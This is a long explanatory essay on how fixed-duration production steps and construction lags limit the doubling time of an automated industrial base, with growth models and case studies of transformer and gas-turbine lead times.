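# Fixed process times in industry and how fast an automated industrial base could double

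## Steps that more labour cannot shorten

An industrial base is the stock of mines, power stations, factories, machines and transport that a society uses to make physical goods. Some of its output goes to people, as cars, fridges and houses, and the rest replaces worn-out equipment or expands the base. An industrial base reproduces itself when it can supply every item it consists of. Its doubling time is the time it needs to produce and put to work as much equipment, plant and infrastructure as it already has.

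Published estimates of how quickly a fully automated industrial base could double range from weeks to several years. Much of the disagreement is about production steps that take a set time however many workers or robots are assigned to them, such as hardening concrete, growing crystals and shipping goods across oceans.

### A base that copies itself

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a set of factories that together can produce everything in the set. Their machines make parts for other machines, which make parts for others again, so no single machine would have to copy itself. The chains are long and they loop: a steelworks needs ore, coal and electricity, a machine builder needs steel and electronics, and a new steelworks needs concrete, steel and machinery. If the base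 is to double, all of these have to grow.

People still work at almost every link in the supply chain. In *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, the economist Philip Trammell proposes a way to measure how much production still depends on labour. He traces a dollar spent on a robot back through the robot maker's suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and adds up how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to wages, leaving taxes aside. When capital's share reaches 100%, nobody works anywhere in the chain, and the industrial base can reproduce itself without labour. For computers and electronic products in the United States, the share is about 40% and has stayed flat over time, so no such base exists yet. The share measures payments rather than tasks, so it doesn't indicate how hard the remaining jobs would be to automate.

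Labour is also the reason industrial economies do not already grow by copying themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a country gains little from building factories it cannot staff. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An AI system that could do any remote job could probably also steer a robot, and factories would then make workers as they make other equipment. Binder supposes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of somebody who earns $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Nobody sells a robot that can do this, and the price is a guess at what one would cost if mass-produced.

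Industry as a whole would take longer than six weeks to double, because the robot needs a plant to work in, with machine tools, power and a stream of materials, and together these cost far more than the robot. In a longer calculation in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), Binder finds that growth would be only a little faster if labour cost nothing, because the rest of the equipment would still have to expand. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, quoted in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, had already stated the general principle that growth may be limited by what is essential and hard to improve, however well an economy does everything else.

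Natural resources aside, how fast the industrial base grows then depends on how much new equipment a given stock of equipment produces in a year, and on the delay between committing materials and having a working plant. Extra robots can shorten that delay where it comes from empty night shifts or a shortage of electricians, but not where it comes from fixed-duration steps, whose length depends on physics, chemistry, distance or the requirements of a test.

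### Loaves and ovens

Suppose a loaf of bread takes an hour to bake. That hour is the latency of the step, the time one item takes to get through, and it stays the same however many loaves are in the oven or bakers are at work. Throughput is the number of loaves that come out per hour. An oven that holds 1,000 loaves has a throughput of 1,000 per hour, and buying nine more ovens of the same size raises it to 10,000. This is parallelism, and it is how manufacturers usually deal with a slow step. Each loaf still takes an hour, and money is tied up in the 10,000 unfinished loaves in the ovens at any moment.

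The baker's other option is to redesign the product or the process so that the slow step gets shorter or drops out. Flatbread bakes in minutes, because heat needs only about a quarter of the time to reach the middle of something half as thick. Redesign also takes time, because each trial batch has to come out of the oven before anyone knows what to change in the next, so extra bakers help only up to a point. The forum post *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological* makes the same argument about a robot factory, whose productivity would not double in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because improvements must go through several rounds of testing.

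The bakery could grow by trading bread for new ovens, delivered immediately, at 10,000 loaves each. With a hundred ovens that each bake a thousand loaves an hour, it could buy ten more ovens every hour. At that growth rate of 10% an hour, it would double in a little over seven hours, much longer than the one-hour bake. If ovens cost 1,000 loaves each, the bakery would double every hour. If one oven's batch were enough to buy three new ovens, the bakery would quadruple every hour, which is equivalent to doubling every half hour.

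A process time therefore does not determine the doubling time, which can be longer or shorter. With a one-hour step, the doubling time could be seven hours or thirty minutes. The one-hour step does make successive cuts in the number of batches needed for a new oven less and less useful. Cutting that number from ten to one shortens the doubling time by more than six hours, but cutting it by a further two-thirds shortens it by only another thirty minutes.

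A floor is the shortest doubling time that remains when labour is unlimited, given stated assumptions about products and processes. For the bakery with ovens that cost 10,000 loaves, it is a little over seven hours. Switching to flatbread or using a cheaper oven would change the floor, so a figure quoted without its assumptions leaves out most of the information.

### Five groups of fixed-duration steps

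Fixed-duration steps differ in what sets their length, and so in what a redesign could do about them.

In one group of steps, heat or matter has to move through a solid. Transformers, which change the voltage of electric power, have cores of steel whose crystals all point nearly the same way. In the essay *The Physical Cliff*, Theo Saville (2026), an engineer who runs a machining-software company, describes how makers roll this steel and then heat it to as much as 1,200 °C to line the crystals up. Heat must reach the middle of each coil, and impurities must move out of the steel. The time such steps take grows with the square of the thickness, so thinner or smaller pieces can shorten it where the product allows them.

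Chemical reactions are another group. Concrete hardens because the cement reacts with water, not because it dries. Practical Engineering (2025), a popular engineering series, describes a short window in which the surface is firm enough to carry finishers and soft enough for them to shape. After that, the crew has to wait while the concrete gains strength. Heat or a different cement speeds up the reaction, but more finishers do not. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* assumes that robots and better planning shorten most durations in the economy, but it keeps the two weeks of curing for factory-made concrete parts.

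The blades in the hottest part of a gas turbine are single crystals of a nickel alloy, grown from one end as a solid front advances through the molten metal. If the front advances too fast, other crystals form and the blade is scrapped. *The Universal Bottleneck* (Saville, 2026) gives a time of 48 to 72 hours per casting cycle. The time depends on the length of the piece divided by the speed of the front, so halving the length halves the time, whereas halving a thickness that heat must cross would cut the time by three-quarters. A foundry with more furnaces can cast more blades in those hours, but it cannot shorten the cycle.

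Other work has to be done in sequence. Chip makers build chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon, lining up each layer with the one beneath. More machines can process more wafers at once, but they cannot add a wafer's fortieth layer before its thirty-ninth. Binder assumes a 90-day production cycle for today's most advanced chips. He also assumes that AI could cut such cycles to a third of their current length, so he evidently does not regard all 90 days as fixed.

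The last group consists of distance and test time. Shipping time is the length of the route divided by the ship's speed, and a test lasts as long as its protocol requires. Saville gives two to four weeks for testing a large power transformer and says this work "cannot be parallelized". That may be true of one transformer, which has to go through electrical and thermal tests in turn, but a factory could build more test bays and test several transformers at once. "Parallelized" can refer to latency or to throughput, and people often confuse the two when arguing about industrial growth.

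Real processes mix these groups, and people sometimes disagree about what belongs in each. Binder lists limits that he thinks no amount of robot labour can remove, including the curing of furnace linings, the preparation of catalysts and the hardening of concrete. He also includes the "yield curves" of chip plants, meaning the period in which a new plant reduces its share of faulty chips. That is mostly a matter of learning from successive trials, so better prediction might shorten it, but could not shorten the hardening of a given cement at a given temperature.

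### Several years, or weeks

Sources disagree about how much such steps slow growth. Saville argues that because of them, an automated industrial base would take several years to double. He estimates that even if every bottleneck in the supply of AI hardware had the priority of the Manhattan Project, most would take three to five years to clear, and the machines that print advanced chips would take longer.

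Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings of an automated industry would take roughly a year each, but expect the time to fall to weeks or even days as the technology improves. They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics does not rule out such short doubling times for a replicator with a brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also cites fruit flies, and suggests that if society can build useful robots that replicate at that rate, industry as a whole could potentially double as fast. An engineer who commented on Binder's third part estimated a doubling time of about five weeks, reasoning that most industrial processes run five times faster when everything is five times smaller.

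Binder's own estimates lie between the two. He estimates about a year with present American production methods, or under two years allowing for construction delays, and four to eight months with methods better suited to cheap labour.

These writers are partly answering different questions. Saville asks how soon particular industries could double their output of particular products, with human workers to train along the way. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of weeks is for machines that nobody has designed. A fly shows that a small, soft thing can copy itself quickly out of food, but not that a power station can. Readers of the forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* met the same difficulty with solar panels, which take time to return the energy used to make them. One reply argued that no hard physical reason makes this take a year rather than a day or two, and gave the example of duckweed,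 a plant that doubles that quickly. That argument is about the limits of technology, and it doesn't establish what a base built from today's panels could do or how many rounds of redesign it would take to reach those limits.

Judging whether an automated industrial base could double in weeks or would need several years starts with calculating how a delay affects the doubling time. Without that calculation, it is impossible to tell whether a month of curing matters. The next step is to separate the physical duration of each process from queues, permits and idle time, because most published figures combine them. The main processes and the ways around them can then be measured, starting with concrete, then metals, chemicals and batteries, then silicon, mines and shipping. Plants also take time to build and start up, and redesigned equipment needs testing before anyone relies on it. Past reductions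 in process times help check how much improvement to expect from redesign. All these durations can then be combined in one calculation.

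## Turning a delay into a doubling time

The simplest model of a growing industrial base has one kind of equipment, which makes more of itself. Each year the equipment produces new equipment worth a times its own value, after replacing whatever has worn out. If a is 2, a factory makes two factories' worth of equipment a year. All of this output goes into expansion, and it starts to work after a lag of L years. The lag runs from when the base commits an input, such as the steel for a new plant, to when the plant starts producing.

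Equipment that starts work today therefore comes from the output of the base as it was L years ago. Suppose the base grows at a steady rate g, compounding continuously. L years ago it was smaller than today by a factor of exp(gL), where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The equipment now coming into service each year, as a share of today's stock, is then a divided by exp(gL). That share is the growth rate:

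g = a·exp(−gL)

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g.

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the base of L years ago smaller compared with today's. Anyone with a calculator can solve the equation by guessing g and correcting the guess. Mathematicians also have a name for the solution, the Lambert W function. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential, so W(10) is about 1.75, because 1.75 times exp(1.75) is about 10. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by L·exp(gL) gives gL·exp(gL) = aL, and so

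g = W(aL)/L

The product aL is the number of copies of itself that the base could make during one lag. With a lag of one year, the results are:

| Yearly output as a multiple of the equipment's value (a) | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 25 days | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 2.5 months |

As with the bakery, the doubling time can be longer or shorter than the lag, so treating them as the same is an error. A hundredfold rise in *a* would shorten the doubling time a hundredfold with no lag, but only sixfold with a one-year lag.

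When aL is well below 1, W(aL) is close to aL, so the growth rate is close to a and the lag slows growth only slightly. Binder's figures for American industry with robots in place of workers correspond to an a of about 0.8. In this one-input model, a three-month lag would lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to a little over a year. When aL is large, W(aL) rises only about as fast as the logarithm of aL, and the lag largely determines the doubling time.

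The base doubles once per lag when aL is about 1.4. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) derives the same equation for a growing cell and calculates what faster growth requires. To double n times per lag, equipment must be n·2ⁿ⁻¹ times as productive as it must be to double once. That is four times as productive for two doublings, 12 times for three, and over 5,000 times for ten. So the lag sets no absolute minimum doubling time, but a base soon reaches a point where it cannot plausibly make its equipment productive enough to grow much faster.

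This equation gives a doubling time of 1.2 hours for the bakery whose ovens cost 1,000 loaves each, but that bakery doubled in exactly one hour. The bakery is faster because every new oven takes a full load as soon as it arrives, while the equation treats equipment as committing its output evenly over time.

### Bacteria that divide faster than they copy their DNA

An industrial base that doubles in less time than it takes to build a plant has to start new plants while earlier ones are still under construction. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* does something similar when it grows quickly, starting a new round of DNA copying before the last one has finished. It takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA and another 20 to separate the copies and divide, and these times barely change as better food makes it grow faster. Yet in a rich broth it can divide about every 20 minutes.

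As Jun and colleagues recount, Charles Helmstetter and Stephen Cooper worked out how in 1968. They gave a growing culture a radioactive ingredient of DNA for a few minutes, then fixed the cells to the underside of a membrane and let a flow of fresh medium carry off the newborn cells. The oldest mothers divided first, so the researchers could use the order in which the daughters came off to tell how old each mother had been when she took up the radioactive ingredient. They used the daughters' radioactivity to tell how fast each mother had been copying DNA. The age at which cells began a new round of copying jumped at doubling times of about 30 and 60 minutes.

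Cooper and Helmstetter explained the jumps by proposing that rounds of copying overlap. Each round starts 60 minutes before the division that separates the two copies. In cells that divide every 20 minutes, the round starts when the dividing cell's grandmother is born, so each cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied.

The drawback is that the cell has to carry more material. At a doubling time of 20 minutes, it holds on average eight copies of the point on the DNA where copying begins. Its average size also increases with the growth rate g, in proportion to exp(gL), where L is the 60 minutes of copying and dividing. The growth equation contains the same factor.

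The comparison with industry holds only in part. A half-copied DNA molecule can itself start to be copied, but a half-built power station generates nothing. Half-built plants don't need to be useful, as long as the industrial base uses the output of its existing plants to start new ones early enough. Also, the experimenter supplies the bacteria's food, whereas an industrial base has to dig up and process its own materials.

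### Goods in the pipeline and machines in use

Plant under construction is material that the base has made but cannot yet use. On a steady growth path, its stock equals the working stock times exp(gL) − 1. In the table's first case, where a is 1 and the lag is one year, the base has about 0.8 units of equipment under construction for every unit at work. With the same lag, it has 4.7 where a is 10, and more than 28 where a is 100 and the base doubles every two and a half months.

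Under Little's law, which factory planners use for any line that runs steadily, work in progress equals throughput multiplied by latency. If a foundry delivers 100 blades a day and each one spends three days in a furnace, there are 300 blades in its furnaces at any time. A growing base has more work in progress than this, because it starts more projects each month than it finishes. With a at 1 and a one-year lag, the base completes equipment worth 57% of its working stock each year, so Little's law would put the work in progress at 57% of that stock, but the true figure is 76%.

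A slow step that occupies machines also reduces how much each machine can produce. If each furnace holds ten blades, the foundry needs 30 furnaces. With a six-day cycle it would need 60 for the same output, so each furnace would produce half as much per year. The longer cycle therefore lowers a as well as lengthening L. In the extreme case, one step ties up all the equipment for the whole lag, and doubling its duration halves a and doubles L. This leaves the product aL unchanged and makes the doubling time exactly twice as long.

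Concrete that hardens on an empty lot ties up little equipment, so a stays nearly the same. If a is 10 and the lag goes from one year to two, the doubling time rises from 4.8 months to 7.5, compared with 9.5 if a also halved. So a month in a costly furnace can slow growth more than a month in a yard, even though both add a month to the lag.

Running more furnaces in parallel does not remove this limit, because an industrial base that is copying itself also has to make the extra furnaces. Jun and colleagues make the same point about cells: doubling the number of machines that replicate also doubles the number of machines to replicate. Getting more out of each machine does help, for example by starting a new item on a line before the last one is finished, but only up to a point. When too many ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, work along one strand of genetic instructions,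 one that stalls holds up all those behind it, which increases latency.

### Many inputs with different lags

A real base needs thousands of inputs, each with its own lag. Suppose making the machine tools for a second base of the same size would take 30 days of the base's entire output, including everything the toolmakers' suppliers use. Those 30 days are the payback time that machine tools add, written τ (tau). The sum of τ over all the inputs is the payback time of the whole base, which is 1/a in the one-input model.

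To grow at rate g, the base has to commit each input i a time Lᵢ before the new capacity starts work. The base was smaller then by a factor of exp(gLᵢ), so the input took up a larger share of its output than it would today. That share is g·τᵢ·exp(gLᵢ), and the shares of all the inputs have to add up to 1:

1 = g·Σ τᵢ·exp(gLᵢ)

where Σ means the sum over all inputs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses an equation of this type to find the fastest possible growth of about 400 American industries, with one lag for buildings and another for everything else.

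No single input can take more than the whole output, so each one the base cannot do without puts a limit on growth by itself:

g ≤ W(Lᵢ/τᵢ)/Lᵢ

An input that needs only 0.4 days of the base's output but has a lag of 90 days, about the length of the production cycle that Binder assumes for advanced chips, has an L/τ of 225. W(225) is about 4.02, so g can be at most 4.02 divided by 90 days, or 4.5% a day. The base could then double in about 15 days, a sixth of the input's lag. At that speed the base would spend all its output on this one input, so the limit can show that an estimate is too fast but not that it is achievable.

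Shortening the input's lag would help more than using less of the input. Halving the lag would lower the limit from 15.5 days to about nine, while a redesign that halved the amount the base needs would lower it only to 13.6. The reverse would hold for an input whose lag is short compared with its payback time.

Inputs with long lags show why an average of lags should be weighted. Suppose a base has a payback time of 20 days, of which inputs with a ten-day lag account for 19.6 days and an input with a 90-day lag accounts for 0.4. Solving the full equation gives a doubling time of 22.7 days. The plain average of the two lags is 50 days, which gives a doubling time of 36 days, far too long. Weighting the lags by payback time gives an average of 11.6 days and a doubling time of 20.5 days. This is a little too short because the average leaves out how growth increases the share of output that early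 commitments take. The slow input is 2% of the payback time, but it takes 19% of output when the base doubles every 22.7 days.

In a base that doubles once a year, the same 90-day lag has only the effect of needing about 19% more of an input. Whether a 90-day step matters therefore depends on how much output goes into it and how fast everything else is growing.

### Measuring the lag

People also overstate lags by adding up steps that run at the same time. If a power station needs three months of foundation work and a turbine that takes nine months to make, and the builder orders the turbine on the first day, both are done in nine months rather than twelve. The longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which planners call the critical path, sets the total time.

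Most inputs wait for less than the full construction time. The steel for a factory's foundations goes in at the start, but the control panels may go in a week before it opens. Binder therefore uses about half the construction time as the lag for buildings, so a factory that takes six months has a lag of about three. This works well when growth is slow. When growth is fast, the early materials count for more, and the rule gives a doubling time that is too short. If the base spreads its spending evenly over a construction time T, the exact growth rate is g = ln(1 + aT)/T. With a at 10 and a one-year construction time, the doubling time is 3.5 months. The half-time rule gives 3.1 months, and assuming all the spending comes on the first day gives 4.8.

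The timing of a project's spending affects growth in ordinary economies too. *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016) compares model economies that differ only in how they spread spending over a project. With two-year projects, an economy that spent most of the money late was 37% richer after 100 years than one that spent it all at the start, and 9% richer than one that spent it evenly. With five-year projects, the gap between late and up-front spending was 110%. A 37% gap over a century is only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, but the effect gets larger as growth speeds up. The studies of real projects cited in the paper disagree about when the money is spent. One estimate for year-long projects puts 70% of the spending in the first half, while others find that most of it comes late.

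A project can also start producing before it is complete. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares self-copying machines that all take one cycle to build a copy but differ in when the copy starts work. Starting from one machine, the population after 20 cycles is in the thousands if each copy has to mature for two cycles first, and in the tens of thousands if it has to mature for one. It is about a million if the copy can start building at once, and in the hundreds of millions if every part of a copy starts work as soon as it is ready.

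In that last case the population grows 2.72-fold per cycle instead of doubling. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions. Putting a copy into service in two halves gives a factor of 2.25 per cycle, and in four quarters gives 2.44. A factory that opens one production line at a time gets some of this benefit, but a blast furnace does not, because it can't run until it is complete. Freitas and Merkle also found that building two copies at once speeds up growth only if the pair takes less than about 1.6 times as long as one copy. Small plants therefore allow faster growth unless large ones are much quicker to build for their size.

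Lags also vary from project to project, and assuming a single typical lag for all of them makes growth look somewhat slower than it would be. An appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments for and against very fast growth, models delays that vary around an average, with many short ones and a few very long ones. In its example, a is two-thirds, so the economy would double in about a year if there were no delays. When the average delay is 18 months, growth falls to about 60% of the rate without delays. The paper treats an average of a few years as most likely. With an average of three years, the same formula gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. If every project took exactly three years, the doubling time would be 2.4 years. Growth is faster when delays vary because quick projects start to produce early and their output compounds while slower ones are still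 under way.

### The first doubling takes longer

Economists call this kind of delay "time to build". In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that the time needed to make capital affects how an economy grows, and in the 1930s Michał Kalecki built a construction delay into a model of business cycles. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) gives the modern version for steady growth. The survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) sets out the same model, in which output today is proportional to the capital of d years ago. If nobody consumes anything, the model reduces to the growth equation above, with a as output minus wear and d as the lag. Consumption slows growth in the full model.

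A model's time step can also act as a construction delay. Bambi and Gori (2012) point out in *Unifying time-to-build theory* that capital made in one step becomes productive in the next. Shortening the step therefore makes capital productive sooner, even though building it takes just as long. They borrow Böhm-Bawerk's example that nobody can build a ship in a day, however often people make decisions. In a spreadsheet of an automated economy with a = 10, yearly steps give a doubling time of 3.5 months and monthly steps give 1.1 months. The modeller has to put the construction delay in separately and keep it fixed when the step changes.

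Bambi proves that his model has exactly one steady growth path and that the economy oscillates as it approaches that path. The oscillations matter a great deal at the beginning, because a base can double faster than its lag only if it already has enough plant under construction. If a is 10 and the lag is one year, but the base starts with nothing under construction beyond replacements, it cannot grow for the first year. The first doubling takes 13 months, including that year, and the next three take 2.4, 4.8 and 6.4 months, before the intervals settle around the 4.8 months in the table.

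Today's industry would be close to this starting position. An industrial base that grows by 3% a year with a two-year lag has plant under construction worth only about 6% of its working stock. If it suddenly put all its output into expansion, its first doubling could hardly take less than two years, even if the equation gives shorter times for later doublings. Projects with shorter lags would finish sooner, but they could double the whole base only if they did not depend on the slower ones.

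## Separating physics from queues, permits and idle time

Estimating a doubling time requires the lag, but manufacturers mostly publish the lead time, which runs from order to delivery. A large gas turbine ordered in 2026 takes about five years to arrive, and for most of that time the factory is working on other customers' turbines.

### Taking a lead time apart

A lead time can include an order backlog, permits, waiting between steps, work that more labour would speed up, and process time that more labour would not shorten. Only some of these belong in the lag.

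| Part of the lead time | How to estimate it | Does it belong in the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Order backlog | Compare today's wait with the wait for the same product when orders were scarce | No, because nobody has committed materials yet |
| Permits and planning | Compare similar projects under stricter and looser rules | Mostly not, because the builder has bought little so far |
| Waiting between steps | Follow one item and note when nothing is happening to it | Yes, but better planning could remove most of it |
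| Labour-limited work | See how much a second and third shift shorten it | Yes, at the length it would have with unlimited labour |
| Process time | Time the step when workers and machines are all standing ready | Yes, in full |

Time that a turbine spends in the order book adds nothing to the lag, because a turbine the factory has not started ties up no steel or other industrial output. The customer may have paid a deposit, but that ties up only money. A long queue does show that there are too few turbine factories. An automated base would have to build more, and the output used to build them counts towards the base's payback time.

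Lead times also depend on which start and end points are used. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute writes in *5-year waits and rising costs* that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, and that a turbine ordered now would, on average, start operating in 2031. The 2031 date includes installing and connecting the turbine, so adding construction time to it would count that work twice.

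By Little's law, a manufacturer's unfilled orders divided by its yearly output give roughly the total wait in years, including both the queue and the time in the factory. The shortest wait that buyers of the same product have had helps separate the two. Making the product cannot require more time than that, since the physics has not changed.

Idle time is easier to work out. A factory that runs 40 hours a week uses less than a quarter of the 168 hours available, so 12 weeks of single-shift assembly would take under three weeks around the clock. Curing and cooling already continue overnight, so dividing the whole factory time by four would overstate the savings.

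Waits between steps are often longest where work passes from one organisation to another. Cambium, a materials company, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *America Can Design Anything. Can it Still Build It?* (2026) that these handovers explain why aerospace firms get quotes of 50 weeks or more for composites and coatings. Different organisations develop, test and make these materials, and each has its own queue. Cambium does all three and says it supplies composites in days to a couple of weeks. It is advertising its own business, and it does not show that its composites are the same ones that take others 50 weeks. If they are, chemistry accounts for at most a tenth of the longer wait.

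### Power transformers

Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025, and 143 weeks for the type that raises the voltage of a power station's output, according to a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie (*Making the Connection*, 2025). In May 2026, the solar industry publication pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years.

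Binder counts about three months for making a large transformer. He excludes the rest of the lead time because it reflects the queue. By his estimate, fabrication takes 13 weeks of the 128-week lead time, or about a tenth.

Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives an average transformer lead time of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The wait grew because demand rose, not because transformers became harder to make. Demand for power-station units rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, pv magazine reports. The trade magazine POWER cites an estimated 30% shortfall in the supply of power transformers for 2025.

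Margins and lead times also suggest that queues lengthen the wait for transformers. Makers' margins on power transformers rose fourfold, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, as one would expect when buyers compete for places in a queue. Meanwhile, lead times for the small transformers on utility poles began to fall because utilities had stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023 and were ordering fewer.

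Of the 128 weeks, about 78 have been added since 2021 and are almost certainly backlog. Another 37 or so predate the boom and cover ordinary queueing, design work and buying materials. The last 13 are fabrication, including Saville's two to four weeks of testing. That leaves nine to 11 weeks for winding the coils, stacking the core, and assembling and drying the unit. Skilled people do much of the winding, so the physical minimum is probably shorter than three months. The split is rough because the 2021 figure is an average over transformers in general.

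The three months also exclude the time needed to make the magnetic steel, which a factory must have before it can stack a core.

### Gas turbines

The three largest gas turbine backlogs in August 2026 were 116 gigawatts (GW) at GE Vernova, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi, according to Jaffe (2026) in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. GE Vernova makes about 20 GW a year and plans to reach 24 GW by 2028 and 30 GW by 2030, the news site AlgeriaTech reports. Clearing its backlog would take 5.8 years at the current rate, or until early 2031 if output rises as planned. The 2031 date fits Martucci's (2026) report in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company is taking reservations for that year.

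Siemens Energy quotes three years or more for a gas turbine (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi Power's regional head spoke of five years (S&P Global 2026, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*). The two firms make similar machines from similar alloys, so metallurgy explains little of the difference.

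Gas turbine buyers waited about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. So at least about three years of the 2025 wait are backlog, and the two years of 2021 probably include some as well. The queue is still growing, because AlgeriaTech puts orders at roughly 110 GW a year and world capacity at 60 to 70 GW. If both stayed there, the wait would lengthen by seven to ten months every year with no change in how turbines are made. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026).

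Customers also pay extra for earlier delivery, according to a Siemens Energy executive quoted by S&P Global. The extra money mostly buys a better place in the queue. A manufacturer might also use it to add a shift, but it could not make metal solidify faster.

Order books are an imperfect measure of future demand. According to a column in The Business Times, *AI's hunger for turbines is sucking in entire industries*, the Japanese investment group SoftBank ordered turbines years ahead without waiting for customers, then took a $3.7 billion write-down in November 2026 after changing its plans. If other buyers also change their plans, the queue could shrink without any increase in turbine production.

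Gas turbine makers could expand faster than they do. GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025) cites S&P Global analysts who say the companies are cautious because they built too much in the early 2000s, and so prefer to extend existing sites. The same analysts say that a shortage of engineering and construction services, which the makers don't control, also delays projects. Of these two constraints, only the caution would disappear at once in an automated industrial base run for growth.

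### How long plants take to build

Economists have measured construction times since at least 1960, mostly to explain business cycles, but their surveys time different things. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) compares earlier surveys by Mayer, Krainer and Montgomery with one by Petya Koeva Brooks, and adds its own data on the planning of 82,303 American projects. *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) takes its dates from newspapers and trade journals. The largest survey of whole projects is *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), which covers Indian projects ranging from steel plants to irrigation canals.

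| Survey | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, industrial plants | Start of planning | Completion | 22 months on average, seven of them planning |
| Krainer, industrial projects | Approval by the company's board | Completion | Two to three years |
| Montgomery, American non-residential buildings | Start of construction | Completion | 17 months on average |
| Koeva Brooks, new plants | Company's announcement | Completion | About two years on average |
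| Millar and colleagues, American commercial buildings | Hiring of an architect | Start of construction | 17 months on average |
| Fernandes and Rigato, Indian projects | Announcement | Completion | 2.5 years for the median project |

Planning takes an average of 17 months for American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses, about as long as building them. Larger projects take longer to plan, so the average rises to more than 28 months when Millar and colleagues weight projects by cost. Local regulation explains some of the variation between cities. Planning times also grew by three to four months between 1999 and 2010, and Millar and colleagues have some anecdotal evidence that official scrutiny increased. But not all of this time is spent on permits, because planning also includes design work and waiting for the market to improve. Projects that developers postponed took about 25 months longer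 to plan.

The Indian data show that builders have some control over speed. From 2015 the central bank's audits forced some banks to set aside more money against bad loans, so firms that relied on those banks could borrow less. Fernandes and Rigato found that these firms started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner. A typical increase in a firm's exposure to those banks raised the chance that an unfinished project would finish in a given period by 6%. Fernandes and Rigato argue that a firm short of credit wants income quickly, so it speeds up projects that are nearly complete. Consistent with this, the projects closest to completion sped up most. These results show that firms had not been building as fast as they could, but a 6% change is weak evidence of how fast they could have gone.

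Koeva Brooks found that lead times were generally not sensitive to project size. In India, a project that costs ten times as much takes only about 1.5 times as long. With the same number of workers, it would take something like ten times as long, so builders evidently put far more people and machines on larger sites.

Industry accounts for about 30% of the variation in Indian construction times, which Fernandes and Rigato treat as a rough guide to the part that technology explains. Much of the remaining variation may also be technical, because each industry includes many kinds of building. Their 2.5-year figure covers only the 42,691 projects they saw completed, out of more than 100,000, so it may understate how long slow projects take.

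None of these surveys recorded how long the concrete cured or how long the equipment sat in a queue. If a factory waits a year for its transformer, its construction time includes that year. Adding a transformer lead time to a two-year survey average would therefore count the same delay twice. Treating the average as a physical minimum would count nights, weekends and planning disputes as physical limits.

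### Three to seven years under wartime effort

Saville accepts that a crash programme would shorten the queues. In *The Universal Bottleneck*, he imagines a Manhattan Project for each bottleneck, with 125,000 workers, unlimited political priority and no regulatory delays. He estimates that the market expects new capacity in 12 to 18 months, but that "what the physics allows" is three to seven years.

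He estimates that transformers would take three to four years, because magnetic steel has to be annealed and too few people can wind coils. Gas turbines would take four to five years. Casting a batch of single-crystal blades takes 48 to 72 hours, and he says new foundries also need two to three years to lower their rejection rates. The longest wait would be for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A single company makes 48 of them a year. He argues that doubling that output would take five to seven years, because the German firm Zeiss has to polish each machine's mirrors to atomic flatness in repeated rounds that take weeks per mirror.

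The process times he cites are far too short to add up to years. A foundry can add furnaces to cast more blades at once. If the industrial base doubled every year, a three-day step would require foundries to start only about 0.6% more blades than they finished. If it doubled every month, the figure would be 7%. Even if a mirror took eight weeks, Zeiss would have to start only 11% more mirrors than it finished in a base that doubled yearly.

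Turbine makers have also planned faster expansion than Saville allows, without any wartime effort. GE Vernova's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company was raising output from 48 turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by 2026, according to Megaproject (2025). At that pace, output would double in roughly three to four years. This was a target, and extending a working factory is easier than starting a new one. The company later planned a much slower expansion, from 20 GW a year to 30 GW by 2030.

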